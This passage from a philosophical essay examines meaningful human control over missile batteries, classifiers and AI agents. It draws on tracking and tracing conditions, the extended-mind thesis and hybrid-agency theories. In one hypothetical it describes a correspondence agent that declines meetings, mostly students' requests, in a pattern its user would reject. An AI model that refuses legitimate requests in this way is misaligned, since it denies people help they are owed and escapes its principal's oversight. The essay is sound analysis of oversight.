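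Closing the sector accounts for part of this success. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can improve control by changing a machine's surroundings as well as the machine. Their example is a separate lane for automated cars that cannot yet deal safely with cyclists.

Now suppose that the equipment is the same but people know different things about it. The programmers know that the battery is safe only in a closed sector. They do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders understand this limit and will respect it. The commander knows that using the battery is a commander's responsibility, but assumes that its software can tell friend from enemy anywhere. The commander switches on automatic fire in a busy sky, and the battery destroys a friendly jet. The programmers understood the battery's limit and the commander accepted responsibility for its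 use, but nobody did both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case with this structure and conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

That verdict may be too quick, because their definition also covers someone who was merely "in the position to understand". If the test reports were on the commander's desk, the commander could have known better and is to blame. A gap exists only if the information was out of reach or the commander had no reason to look for it. A formal targeting procedure does not settle the matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge a weapon's accuracy, legal compliance, resistance to tampering and need for supervision just because the rules require them to.

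### Which reasons, and whose?

A system can respond to some of a person's reasons but not to others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore order reasons by their distance from the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the behaviour in time, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and usually earlier, such as the plan to get home safely or the norms of traffic law. An automated car may respond to every proximal reason to slow down or change lanes and still take risks that the driver's plan rules out. Something similar happened with the launcher that destroyed the F-18 in 2003. It responded at once to the director's order to come to ready, but not to the plan behind the order, which was to prepare without firing.

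*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this ordering to software agents. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Over a week, the agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines: the slot is full or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The research leader cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern, which no single refusal reveals. Approving each message would not help much and would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write down purposes, limits, considerations and conditions for handing a decision back, and revise them after inspecting what the agent has done.

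The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an act whether or not the person is aware of them. A system that tracks only motivating reasons, the ones that move a person to act, may act on its user's mistakes. For example, the crew that shot down the British Tornado took it for a missile, and that belief was their motivating reason. The fact that the aircraft was a friendly jet was a normative reason not to fire.

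Veluwenkamp's reading conflicts with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own cases. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In their view, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. But the commander had a decisive normative reason not to attack, and the weapon did not respond to that reason. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon therefore fails the tracking condition, yet the commander is clearly responsible. At least in this case, tracing is enough to identify the responsible person.

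Veluwenkamp also worries that some normative reasons are agent-neutral, that is, reasons for anyone. If the likely death of a pilot is a reason not to fire, it is a reason for the programmer, the commander and the operator. A battery's response to this reason doesn't by itself make it responsive to any particular one of them, so tracking cannot show which of them is in control. Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The research leader has a duty to these students as their supervisor, so an agent that tracks that duty tracks the leader's own reason. They accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody has such a role.

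The reply works well for one person and one assistant. It is less helpful for the battery, because programmers and commanders both have roles that oblige them to protect friendly aircraft. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone settle who is responsible. Tracking would then determine only whether the system responds to what it should. This also gives a sensible result for the unlawful attack, where the weapon served a responsible person but did not respond to the reasons that mattered.

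### Four properties for designers

Engineers need a more specific definition of "responsiveness to moral reasons" before they can build it into a system. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the two conditions into four properties and illustrate them with automated cars and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The system needs an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical limits. A hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be, and everyone understands this without being told. The proper limits of hiring software are much less obvious, so its designers have to find out what employers and applicants care about and write the limits down. For the battery, the closed sector would be part of this domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the domain's boundaries will stay blurred, because people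 disagree about morality and much of what matters is hard to quantify.

People and software also need compatible models of the task and of each other's abilities. If a driver believes the car is in charge but the car's software treats the driver as in charge, the driver is in danger even if both are working normally.

The third property is that people should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A car that warns its driver at the last second leaves the driver with authority but very little ability. A manager who signs off hiring recommendations without engaging with them is in a similar position. This property protects operators from a misuse of the tracing condition. An organisation might try to satisfy tracing by training one person to understand the system and making that person sign for it, but a signatory who cannot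 change or stop the system is a scapegoat rather than a controller. Ability also has psychological limits. Mecacci and colleagues note that drivers who only monitor a car lose attention, much as missile crews do.

Finally, the system's actions must be explicitly linked to people's decisions. People should be aware of their responsibility when they make a morally important decision, and anyone who later examines an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which could be met even if no one could identify the responsible person. Logs and reports can provide evidence of these links, but they can also become a formality. Baum and colleagues warn that documented rules and regular inspections may create an appearance of control where there is none.

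### Decisions that emerge from interaction

In *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*, Soltanzadeh (2024) argues that the whole approach rests on a mistaken picture of how people and tools work together. His theory defines agency by the impact things have, but his objections do not depend on accepting it.

One of Soltanzadeh's objections concerns tracing. Maps, radar and ultrasound help produce the thinking that leads to a decision, so some decisions emerge from the interaction between a person and a device. In his view, nobody can trace the outcome of such a decision back to an individual human, because tracing works only where people and machines function independently of each other. He also doubts that "control" is the right word, because it suggests that influence runs in one direction.

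An operator's decision to fire often fits his description. The label suggests a missile, the operator's training encourages trust in labels, and the countdown discourages double-checking. None of these alone would have caused the launch, and picking one as its source would be arbitrary.

But an outcome can be traced to a person's decision even when several causes interact to produce it. Alcohol, a wet road and perhaps another car combine to cause the drunk driver's crash, and it still traces back to the decision to drink. Tracing depends on whether someone understood, or could have understood, how the parts would behave together. A commander who knows that tired crews approve nearly every label can foresee that they are likely to approve a wrong one, even if no individual approval is predictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also include the operators and their interfaces in the system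 whose behaviour has to track reasons, so they do not assume that people and machines work separately.

Tracing fails, as Soltanzadeh says, when nobody could have foreseen how the operator and the software would behave together. That does not refute the account, because the account implies that such a system is not under meaningful human control. His objection is more troubling if these cases are very common, since a condition that almost no modern system meets would be of little use to a designer, however sound in principle. How common such cases are depends partly on testing, because an army that tests its software and its crews separately will not learn how they behave together.

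Soltanzadeh also objects that these theories give operators a role because operators can reason, even though they can also get tired, frightened or biased. This is a fair criticism of rules that only require a human to be present, but it is weaker against guidance control, which depends on the process that actually led to the action. If fatigue or automation bias has made that process unresponsive to reasons, the operator lacks guidance control, even if they could have responded to reasons when rested.

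### Reasons that tools helped to form

Soltanzadeh objects more fundamentally to the tracking condition, which requires a system under control to respond to human reasons. This suggests that people first form their reasons and machines then act on them. He traces this picture to classic works on intention and practical reason, which he says were written before anyone realised how much technologies contribute to thinking. If tools help to form the reasons, he argues, the tracking condition implicitly assumes the instrumental view.

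This is less of a problem for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven than he suggests. They expect a system's report about the world to change what its users have reason to do, and they require the system to adapt when that happens. But in their examples, the system gives a fact to someone whose standards are already settled. They say little about a system that gradually changes those standards.

The best answer is that a reason can be a person's own even if a tool helped to form it. An ultrasound scan may show expectant parents that their child has a heart defect. Without the scan, they would not have considered choosing a hospital with a cardiac surgeon, but the choice is still as much theirs as any other. People acquire nearly all their reasons with help from parents, teachers, books and instruments. Fischer's account of ownership allows for this because it treats moral education as the normal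 way people come to own their decisions. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies a similar idea to ethics research written with AI. It interprets the tracing condition as requiring the author to understand the result and endorse it as their own intellectual contribution, but not to produce it unaided.

Veluwenkamp's reading offers another answer. If systems should track normative reasons, it does not matter where people's motives came from. For example, an aircraft's being an airliner is a reason not to fire at it whatever anyone believes, and a display on a screen cannot change that. But somebody still has to decide what the normative reasons are and check that the system responds to them. They can only use their own judgement, which the same tools may have shaped.

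### When the tools have corrupted the reasons

A commander might work for two years with targeting software that regularly marks men as suspicious when they gather near a certain kind of vehicle, and come to see them that way too. When the army updates the software, the commander helps set the new criteria and includes such gatherings. The software now responds closely to the commander's reasons. The commander knows how it works, accepts responsibility for it and sincerely endorses the criteria. Both conditions for control seem to hold, at least if tracking concerns motivating reasons, but the agreement between the commander and the software is no evidence that either is right.

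To the person whose standards change, this seems just like learning. A radiologist who gets better at noticing small tumours after two years of using good software has also changed their standards under its influence, but no one would call those standards corrupted. An adequate account of control has to distinguish the radiologist from the commander, and tracking and tracing don't do this in their current form.

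The ownership condition excludes brainwashing, but it does not clearly exclude the commander's case. Fischer describes ownership as "subjective" and "historical", because it depends on how people see themselves and on how they came to do so. The commander believes, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly blame them, as ownership requires. Nobody coerced or deceived the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also list "strong nudging" among the things that undermine ownership, but they do not say how strong a nudge must be.

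Responsiveness has its own weakness, which Todd and Tognazzini illustrate with a character called Tony. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. His decision-making is generally responsive to reasons, so he seems to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's definition. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Todd and Tognazzini think the definition should also require that the person be able to recognise the reason that actually applied.

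Tools can produce this kind of local blindness. An operator may be ready to hold fire for airliners, for friendly jets that identify themselves and for doubtful tracks, but have a display that never shows when a transponder is faulty. This operator would pass most tests of responsiveness to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini's proposed addition would catch the problem, and it gives designers something definite to check, which is whether the display lets a user discover the facts that would count against acting. It does not catch the commander's problem so easily, because the commander can see the men and the vehicle clearly but has learned to give them the wrong weight.

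Current attempts to measure control have the same problem. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines records of how drivers behave in partly automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. This can reveal drivers who feel in control but are not. But the commander's feelings and behaviour would agree, so the method would not reveal a lack of control.

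For *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) held a focus group with five experts on robots that hand morally sensitive decisions to a human and make the rest themselves. They suggest counting how often the human steps in, and how often they don't, when the robot fails to hand over a sensitive decision. They also require that the robot's explanations not bias the operator. But counting the misses requires someone who already knows which situations are morally sensitive. If that person learned to recognise them from the robot, the count will understate the misses.

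A test for corrupted reasons therefore needs a standpoint that the tool has not shaped. One possible test is whether people would keep a reason after learning how they acquired it. The radiologist could see from biopsies that the software had been right about the small tumours. The commander might find that nobody had checked what the men near the vehicles were doing. This test works when there is evidence from outside the system, though a person whose standards have changed enough may see that evidence and not change their mind.

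Other people can supply the missing standpoint. Baum and colleagues want people affected by an agent's actions to be able to challenge those actions, so the students who lost their supervision meetings could complain even if the research leader had come to find the pattern natural. They add that this requires recognised standing and the means to use it. Students in a department may have both, but the men near the vehicle have neither and will usually not know that the criteria exist until someone has acted on them.

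## The view that a tool can become part of the operator's own reasoning

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could treat operators and their interfaces as one mechanism because other philosophers had already argued that tools can be parts of a mind. The best-known argument is in *The extended mind*, where Clark and Chalmers (1998) hold that a person's thinking can include things outside the body. If they are right, an operator who relies on a screen may be thinking with it, as other people think with their memories, and the screen would then be part of the reasoning that leads to a decision rather than something separating the operator from it.

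### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about a second to rotate a shape ninety degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to select the button. They often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does, the implant's work would surely be part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull. Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that something in the world is part of a person's thinking when it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

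Clark and Chalmers extend this claim to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions in the way her memory guides hers. On their view, if he had written "51st Street", he would have believed that the museum was there instead, even if everything inside his head had been the same.

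One objection is that somebody could take the notebook away. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga has beliefs now even though a surgeon could tamper with her brain.

Clark and Chalmers do not think that every reference book is part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook is a clear case because it has four features. He rarely acts without consulting it when its contents are relevant. He can easily get the information in it. He automatically endorses what he finds there. And he consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

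### From thinking to control

A doctor who recalls a drug's side effects still controls the prescription, because remembering is part of how she decides. If consulting a well-integrated tool is also part of how she decides, then relying on the tool reduces her control no more than relying on memory does. Guidance control seems to allow this, because neither of its conditions, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, requires the process to take place inside the head.

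This argument is a reconstruction that joins Clark and Chalmers's premise about thinking to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's premise about mechanisms. Other philosophers have defended parts of it. Noller, in *Extended human agency*, describes AI as an extension of human agency in practical and moral terms. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, sketches a case for treating an ability that comes from a device as the user's own when assigning praise and blame, if the device is well enough integrated into the user's thinking.

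The closest published argument is in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025), where Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues discuss devices that take over part of a person's thinking without being autonomous themselves. They consider a person with such a device a single extended agent, whereas the hybrid-agency thesis attributes agency only to a combination of people and technologies. One of their imaginary users, Riku, cannot read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone and cannot consider what to do about it. A helmet that recognises emotions from faces and voices gives him this information. Once he uses it habitually, Telakivi and colleagues regard him as morally responsible in situations where he was not responsible before.

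Other devices can reduce their users' control. In one example, Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes feeds him vivid images of events that never happened. He comes to base his moral decisions on them, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he can no longer deliberate adequately. His case shows that comparing a tool to memory does little to establish that its user is in control. Memory itself can deprive people of control, as it would if someone had planted false memories in them, so a tool that works just like memory may do so too.

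Telakivi and colleagues also point out that a tool could be part of someone's cognition without being part of the agent. They suggest starting from the capacities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever provides those capacities as part of that agent. Riku's helmet would then be part of him, while Jari's enhancer would be an outside influence that suppresses his agency. This matches most people's intuitions, but it means one has to know whether a tool helps or hinders the operator's agency before deciding whether it is part of the operator. Its being a part therefore cannot be evidence that the operator is in control. The extended-mind thesis can still be used against the view that a tool takes away control simply because it is outside the head.

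### A notebook, a radar display and a classifier

Clark and Chalmers's conditions give different results for the tools that operators use.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Radar display | Frequently updated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Yes | Yes, on duty | Yes, on duty, if the data links hold |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, after training | Yes for the label, no for the grounds |
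| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Partly, since operators learn to expect false echoes | Yes for a trusting operator, no for a careful one |
| Past endorsement | Yes, of each entry | Only of the instrument | At most of an earlier version |

The availability condition raises the fewest problems. Clark and Chalmers don't think Otto loses his beliefs when he is in the shower and cannot read his notebook. Likewise, an operator needs the display only while on duty. The display would fail the condition if it were often unavailable when needed, as the Gettysburg's data link was on the evening the ship fired on two American jets.

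The operator can easily read the classifier's label but usually cannot find out which features of the track produced it. The label can still count as a belief, because people often forget how they learned something. Inga, for example, may not remember who told her where the museum is. Not knowing the source matters more for supervision, because an operator who doesn't know the grounds for a label has little to examine.

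Requiring that a person has already endorsed the information suits a notebook, which stores what its owner already accepted, but a radar display provides new information. Eyesight would fail this requirement too, because nobody endorses what they see before they see it. For tools that provide new information, it makes more sense to ask whether the person has endorsed the instrument. A radar operator who learned in training what the set can and cannot show has endorsed it, but an operator whose classifier changed last night has endorsed only the previous version.

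### Automatic endorsement and supervision

Automatic endorsement is the condition that causes the most difficulty. It helps make Otto's notebook part of his mind, but an operator who automatically endorses a classifier's labels is not supervising it. An operator with severe automation bias would fully meet the condition. People cite Stanislav Petrov as an example of human control because he doubted the missile warning instead of automatically endorsing it.

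The same conflict arises with ordinary devices. *Taking iPhone Seriously* considers Chalmers's suggestion that a smartphone with satellite navigation is part of its owner's mind, and concludes that the conditions for extending the mind are incompatible with people's responsibilities in everyday activities. A driver who accepts every instruction from the phone may meet those conditions, but should still have checked that the route led to the right one of two towns with the same name.

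Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, himself recognised that the better a device works as part of someone's mind, the less that person can notice and evaluate it. He answers that people can check their tools without being aware of doing so. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, describe the kind of process this would involve. They favour a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and gives less weight to unreliable sources. Someone crossing a road in fog, for example, relies less on sight without having to decide to.

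This answer works better for Otto than for a missile crew. If his notebook gives the wrong street, he will find no museum there, and after several such mistakes he will presumably begin to hesitate. A crew might have only a handful of engagements in a whole war, and may never learn whether the labels it accepted were correct. Its members then have little experience from which to develop even an unconscious sense of the classifier's reliability, and an update may make that experience out of date. *Extended circularity* raises the related problem that attempts to hold extended thinking to proper standards of knowledge seem to end in a circle. In the cabin, this could happen if operators judged the classifier's reliability by how often its labels matched their own impressions of a track, after the labels had already influenced those impressions.

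A defender could instead weaken the condition. People sometimes doubt whether they locked the front door and go back to check, but the memories they doubt are still their own. Automatic endorsement might therefore mean trust by default, which a person can suspend when something seems wrong. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and follows it without question when everything seems to be going well. She could barely find her way without the app, but she is competent when she uses it, and she still controls the taxi. If she noticed that the app was directing her onto a closed road, she could ignore it.

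The weaker condition makes the view plausible for many tools, though it depends on the user having enough time and information to become suspicious. Using a tool still differs from supervising one. The taxi driver's job is to reach an address, and the app helps her get there. An operator who approves a classifier's targets is meant to provide a second judgement in case the first is wrong. If the classifier is part of the operator's reasoning, there is only one judgement, and an army that treats the operator as an independent safeguard counts that judgement twice. So the extended-mind view fits a drone's sensor operator, who steers a camera to see, much better than it fits someone whose task is to approve a label.

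### Tools that other people can change

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else had put in his notebook, and they leave the question open. White and colleagues report that the philosopher Kim Sterelny once argued against counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind because others could sabotage it, though he later softened this view. Sabotage is a remote possibility for Otto, but other people routinely change an operator's tools. Manufacturers update classifiers and commanders adjust their settings, sometimes without telling the crew.

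If the classifier were part of the operator's mind, such changes would be serious. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, consider what the extended-mind thesis would imply for a proposed right to mental integrity, which protects people from nonconsensual interference with their minds. Without defending the thesis, they argue that if it is true, someone who tore the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after he had decided to go there could infringe this right, much as someone who chemically altered Inga's memory would. By the same reasoning, an unannounced update would be an intervention in the operator's mind. Perhaps operators consent to such interventions when they take the job. Many people will find it easier to believe that the classifier was never part of the operator's mind.

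Fischer's ownership condition gives a more modest version of the worry. An operator who has learned how one version of a classifier behaves, and accepts responsibility for relying on it, has not done the same for a version installed overnight. The operator might agree in advance to rely on whatever version is current, and would then own that choice, as people own a decision to toss a coin without controlling how it lands. But this consent need not give the operator any influence over the classifier's behaviour or any knowledge of what has changed.

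It also matters how someone makes the change. One of the accounts of mental interference that Tesink and colleagues collect concerns changing a person's mental states "through non-rational means". Changing someone's mind by giving reasons does not usually count as manipulation. A manufacturer could tell a crew that the new version treats slow aircraft near the coast as suspicious, explain why and let the crew practise with it. The operators could then object, or adjust how much they trust the label. A silent update gives them no chance to do either. It can undermine ownership even without malice, because it affects the operators' decisions while bypassing their judgement.

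A tool's influence can become unwelcome even when the operator chose the tool freely. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Reko, who adopts an AI assistant to plan his busy days. It schedules tasks, drafts replies and advises him to give some things up, until he feels that he is no longer in charge. They describe him as manipulated by the device, although he adopted it himself and it did roughly what he wanted. A company that controls the assistant could influence many such users at once. *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, describes human and AI thinking as already merging, on terms largely set by a few powerful people and organisations.

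Research on cognitive enhancement adds a difficulty about blame. Gordon discusses a bystander who does not know how to give chest compressions to a man who has collapsed. If a first-aid course would have obliged the bystander to help, then a phone app that provides the same ability plausibly does too. The principle that greater ability brings greater responsibility is less obvious than this example suggests, since Gordon also cites preliminary survey evidence that the public sees no obvious link between taking enhancement drugs and having greater responsibility. For a missile crew, the principle implies that operators with a better classifier must avoid mistakes that their predecessors could not have avoided. That is fair if they have mastered the classifier. But if the manufacturer has introduced an unnoticed fault, treating the classifier's label as the operator's own belief makes the manufacturer's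 error look like a lapse in the operator's memory.

### Generative AI and the critics

In recent work, White, Clark and colleagues discuss homes and workplaces that, unlike a notebook, learn about their occupants and act without instructions. They imagine Utto, who works from home and suffers from stress. His surroundings monitor his blood glucose to predict when his energy will dip, reschedule his tasks to suit, and slow his incoming email when he is concentrating. Utto doesn't consult this system, so the conditions that suited Otto's notebook fit it poorly. White and colleagues conclude that the boundaries of the mind are always shifting, and that such a system can extend a person's ability to anticipate and manage demands on body and mind. They also warn that it could pander to a person's lesser preferences and so undermine their agency.

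This broader version of the thesis gives less support to claims about control. The comparison with memory was convincing because Otto wants something, looks up a fact and acts on it. But Utto's system changes his options before he has considered them. An operator may be in a position similar to Utto's if software selects which tracks appear on the screen.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, examine whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. They connected a model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications so that it could answer questions in his manner. When someone asks a question, a separate application searches the database and passes the most relevant extracts to the model. The paper concludes that the model is probably not an extended thinker, partly because it never starts a search and passively receives what the application has found, whereas Otto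 reaches for his notebook himself. This is the lead author's view, and the paper notes that not all three authors agree on how much the model's passivity matters.

Their conclusion concerns the model, but the same test applies to people. An operator who asks the system for a track's altitude is in Otto's position, while one who waits for a label to appear is more like the model. Smart and colleagues allow that a helper who anticipates Otto's needs might still be part of his extended thinking, so receiving information passively may not rule this out. But they also mention newer models that can initiate their own searches, so it is rather odd to give human operators no choice about when to search.

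Generative AI also produces content that its user never had in mind. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduces the term "midtended" for such creative work, which lies somewhere between directing a process from within and extending it into the world. For example, an engineer who accepts a software agent's plan may endorse every step without having thought of any of them.

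Critics doubt that such tools are parts of the mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI, from simple tool use to full participation in a person's cognition. Systems that organise or retrieve information for a person are common and belong to the second level, which Shi calls scaffolding. Long-running agents that share records with their users may reach the fourth. Shi finds that nobody has established a case of the fifth, in which person and machine would maintain a shared understanding of events and revise it over time. A navigation system can be indispensable and still be only a scaffold, so reliability and dependence are not enough to make a tool part of a person's cognition. Telakivi and colleagues report that the philosopher Michael Wheeler similarly suggests treating some risky kinds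 of AI as outside influences on thinking rather than parts of it.

Telakivi and colleagues cite other philosophers who argue that the main ethical questions, about responsibility, autonomy and manipulation, stay the same whether a device is part of the mind or merely influences it. This is largely true of the missile crew, who on either view need to know what the last update changed.

Clark and Chalmers emphasise automatic endorsement, whereas Shi's highest level requires that people be able to correct the shared understanding and keep authority over it. This difference matters for supervision. A classifier that sends labels to an operator but never changes in response to the operator's objections would fail Shi's test, however much the operator trusted it. It would come closer to passing if the operator could dispute a label, see the evidence and have the correction affect later labels,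 and the operator would still be supervising.

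## The view that agency is spread across people and technologies

On the extended-mind view, someone who thinks with a notebook or a classifier is still one person making up their own mind. Several sociologists and philosophers of technology think this view still relies too much on the older idea that a human being is complete before taking up a tool. They hold that people and technologies change each other and together produce what gets done. Soltanzadeh calls the strict version of this idea, on which no member of the combination is an agent, the hybrid-agency thesis. If it is right, it would be a mistake to ask whether the operator controls the outcome, because the outcome comes from the combination.

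Soltanzadeh attributes the thesis to three thinkers, but they mean different things by "agency", and at least two of them do not hold the strict version.

### Guns and speed bumps

In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), the French sociologist Bruno Latour set out to "give activity back to objects". His best-known example is the American argument about guns, which he develops in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, because carrying one can turn an angry citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, and that the gun only makes the killing quicker.

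Latour thinks both sides go wrong by treating either the person or the technology as fixed. Suppose a man wants to hurt an enemy, is not strong enough, and picks up a gun. He may do just what he intended, in which case the gun was a mere tool. More often, Latour believes, the man's aim changes, and he now wants to kill rather than injure. The gun has changed too, from a thing in a drawer to a weapon pointed at somebody. Latour concludes that action is a property of "associated entities". For example, he writes that flying is something the US Air Force does, not B-52 bombers.

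People can also hand over part of an action to an object and then leave. When campus engineers install a speed bump, drivers who used to slow down for the students' sake now do so to protect their suspension. The engineers have left, but their decision still affects every car. Absent people affect an air defence crew in much the same way, since whoever set the missile profile is not there when a track appears on the screen.

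In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) counts anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs as an actor. An object need not cause an action to qualify. A basket does not cause anyone to fetch provisions, but he lists many lesser things an object can do, such as allow, encourage, suggest or block. He also denies asserting an absurd symmetry between people and things. But a single radar set is an actor by this definition. Latour therefore seems to hold that action belongs to the combination while its members still count as actors, which is a weaker claim than the hybrid-agency thesis.

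### Agency as something nobody has

Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, starts from the physicist Niels Bohr's account of measurement. Bohr held that "position" has meaning only when the apparatus has fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table. "Momentum" requires movable parts, so no single arrangement can give both a definite meaning. Barad illustrates this with the two-slit experiment, in which light passing through two slits forms a pattern typical of waves. If experimenters modify the apparatus to detect which slit each particle of light goes through, the pattern disappears. On Bohr's account, the two results do not conflict because each describes light together with a particular apparatus, not light by itself.

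Barad extends this to everything. Things acquire definite boundaries and properties through what Barad calls "intra-action", rather than having them before they interact. In intra-action, a particular arrangement separates what is observed from what observes it. Agency is the continual remaking of such arrangements, "an enactment, not something that someone or something has". Barad therefore denies that the operator, the radar or the combination of the two has agency as a property. Barad also thinks that talk of mediation has hindered a fuller account of the empirical world.

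This view is hard to apply in full to air defence, because the British Tornado was a jet with a crew before any radar beam touched it, whatever may be true of light. Barad thinks it unjustified to confine Bohr's insight to laboratories, but even a reader who disagrees can accept that whether the jet counted as a target depended on a profile, a threshold and a set of labels that people had chosen.

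### Verbeek on freedom

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view is closer to the operator's situation. He sees agency as the product of associations between people and technologies. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* says he offers his theory of mediation as an alternative to seeing technology either as a dangerous power opposed to humanity or as a set of neutral instruments. *Homo faber Revisited* describes his term "cyborg intentionality", which covers several ways in which a technology helps direct a person's mind at the world. These include reading a newspaper through glasses and cases in which the person and the device merge.

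Verbeek does not think devices have goals or consciousness. *Can health technologies be “care optimizers”?* explains his claim with software that steers a doctor's judgement by presenting some treatments and leaving out others. He also does not consider devices equal to people. *The Ethics of Supernumerary Robotic Limbs. An Enactivist Approach* quotes his remark that technologies play "an active, though not a final, role in morality".

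If technologies help to form decisions, people cannot be free by deciding without their influence. Verbeek finds a different idea of freedom in the late work of Michel Foucault, who turned from studying how institutions dominate people to studying how people shape themselves. *Performing askēsis with technology. Interaction with healthcare innovations* quotes Verbeek's statement that freedom "is not the absence of factors that steer and shape the subject". He locates it in a person's relation to those factors. People become freer as they notice how a technology affects them and help to shape its influence.

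The doctor cannot unsee the software's list of treatments. But she could write down her own list first, find out how the software selects treatments, ask what it left out, or decide to consult it only for certain patients. These steps give her a say in how the software influences her, even though they don't remove the influence. Verbeek wants the same attention to influence while engineers are still designing the technology. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology* describes this as an ethics of "accompaniment", concerned with how to live with a technology as well as whether to allow it.

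Shaping one's relation to a technology is more workable than judging without any tools, and this explains why mediation as such need not threaten anyone's agency. But it requires time, information and some power to change things. A crew with six seconds has none of these, so its members would have to shape their relation to the classifier during their own training, or somebody would have to do it for them.

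The idea also sets no obvious minimum for what counts as freedom, since an operator who learns that the display is steering him and doesn't care still has a relation to its influence. Freedom presumably requires at least the ability to alter or refuse that influence, and a Patriot crew that had only ever learned to trust the system could not seriously do either. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* questions whether finding the right theory of mediation leads to the right ethical views, and treats mediation as a lasting problem.

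### The radar and the ever larger unit

Soltanzadeh shares the relational thinkers' dislike of the instrumental view but rejects the hybrid-agency thesis. He imagines an operator who uses radar to detect incoming missiles. According to the thesis, neither the operator nor the radar is an agent, but the pair is. The pair reports to the unit's commander, who has an anti-missile system. Together they intercept missiles, so they form a larger combination. That combination becomes the agent, and the pair, now only part of it, loses its agency. But the unit belongs to an army, the army has allies, and the same reasoning applies at every step. The only agent left is something like an alliance of states, which doesn't help explain why the unit missed a missile.

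He also objects that the thesis is no use in law, where courts have to identify the individuals who are liable for a wrong and cannot try a combination of an operator, a radar and a commander. This objection is slightly overstated, because companies and states can be liable too, and a victim's family may care more about compensation than about which officer was at fault. But a state that has paid compensation still needs to know whom to discipline or retrain, and it cannot work that out from the thesis.

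A defender could answer that the thesis gives agency to whatever combination produced a particular outcome, and that this combination differs between outcomes. The operator and the radar produced the commander's belief that a missile was coming, and the whole unit produced the interception. Latour's example of a lecturer's overhead projector fits this reply. The projector counts as one thing, hardly noticed, until it breaks down. When repairers gather round it, it becomes a lens, a bulb and a hundred other parts, each with its own job. The number of things depends on what has gone wrong, and an investigator would likewise divide the battery into parts only as far as the failure required.

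The reply stops the regress, but accepting it means giving up the strict thesis. If the operator and the radar keep their agency as a pair inside the unit, then a member of a combination can be an agent. It would take a further argument to show why a person could not be one too.

The regress would probably not trouble Barad, who says that an apparatus has no inherent outside boundary. Somebody has to draw one, and any boundary excludes something. Hollin and co-authors think Barad's work may be most useful for an ethics of exclusion. Accident inquiries show why such an ethics might be needed. After the F-18 shooting, the Army board looked at what people should have done once the missile was in the air, while Hawley also considered their training. Each had drawn a boundary, and the tactical director's reputation depended on which one the Army accepted. Barad gives a reason to make investigators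 justify the boundaries they draw, but no rule for choosing them.

### Agency as impact

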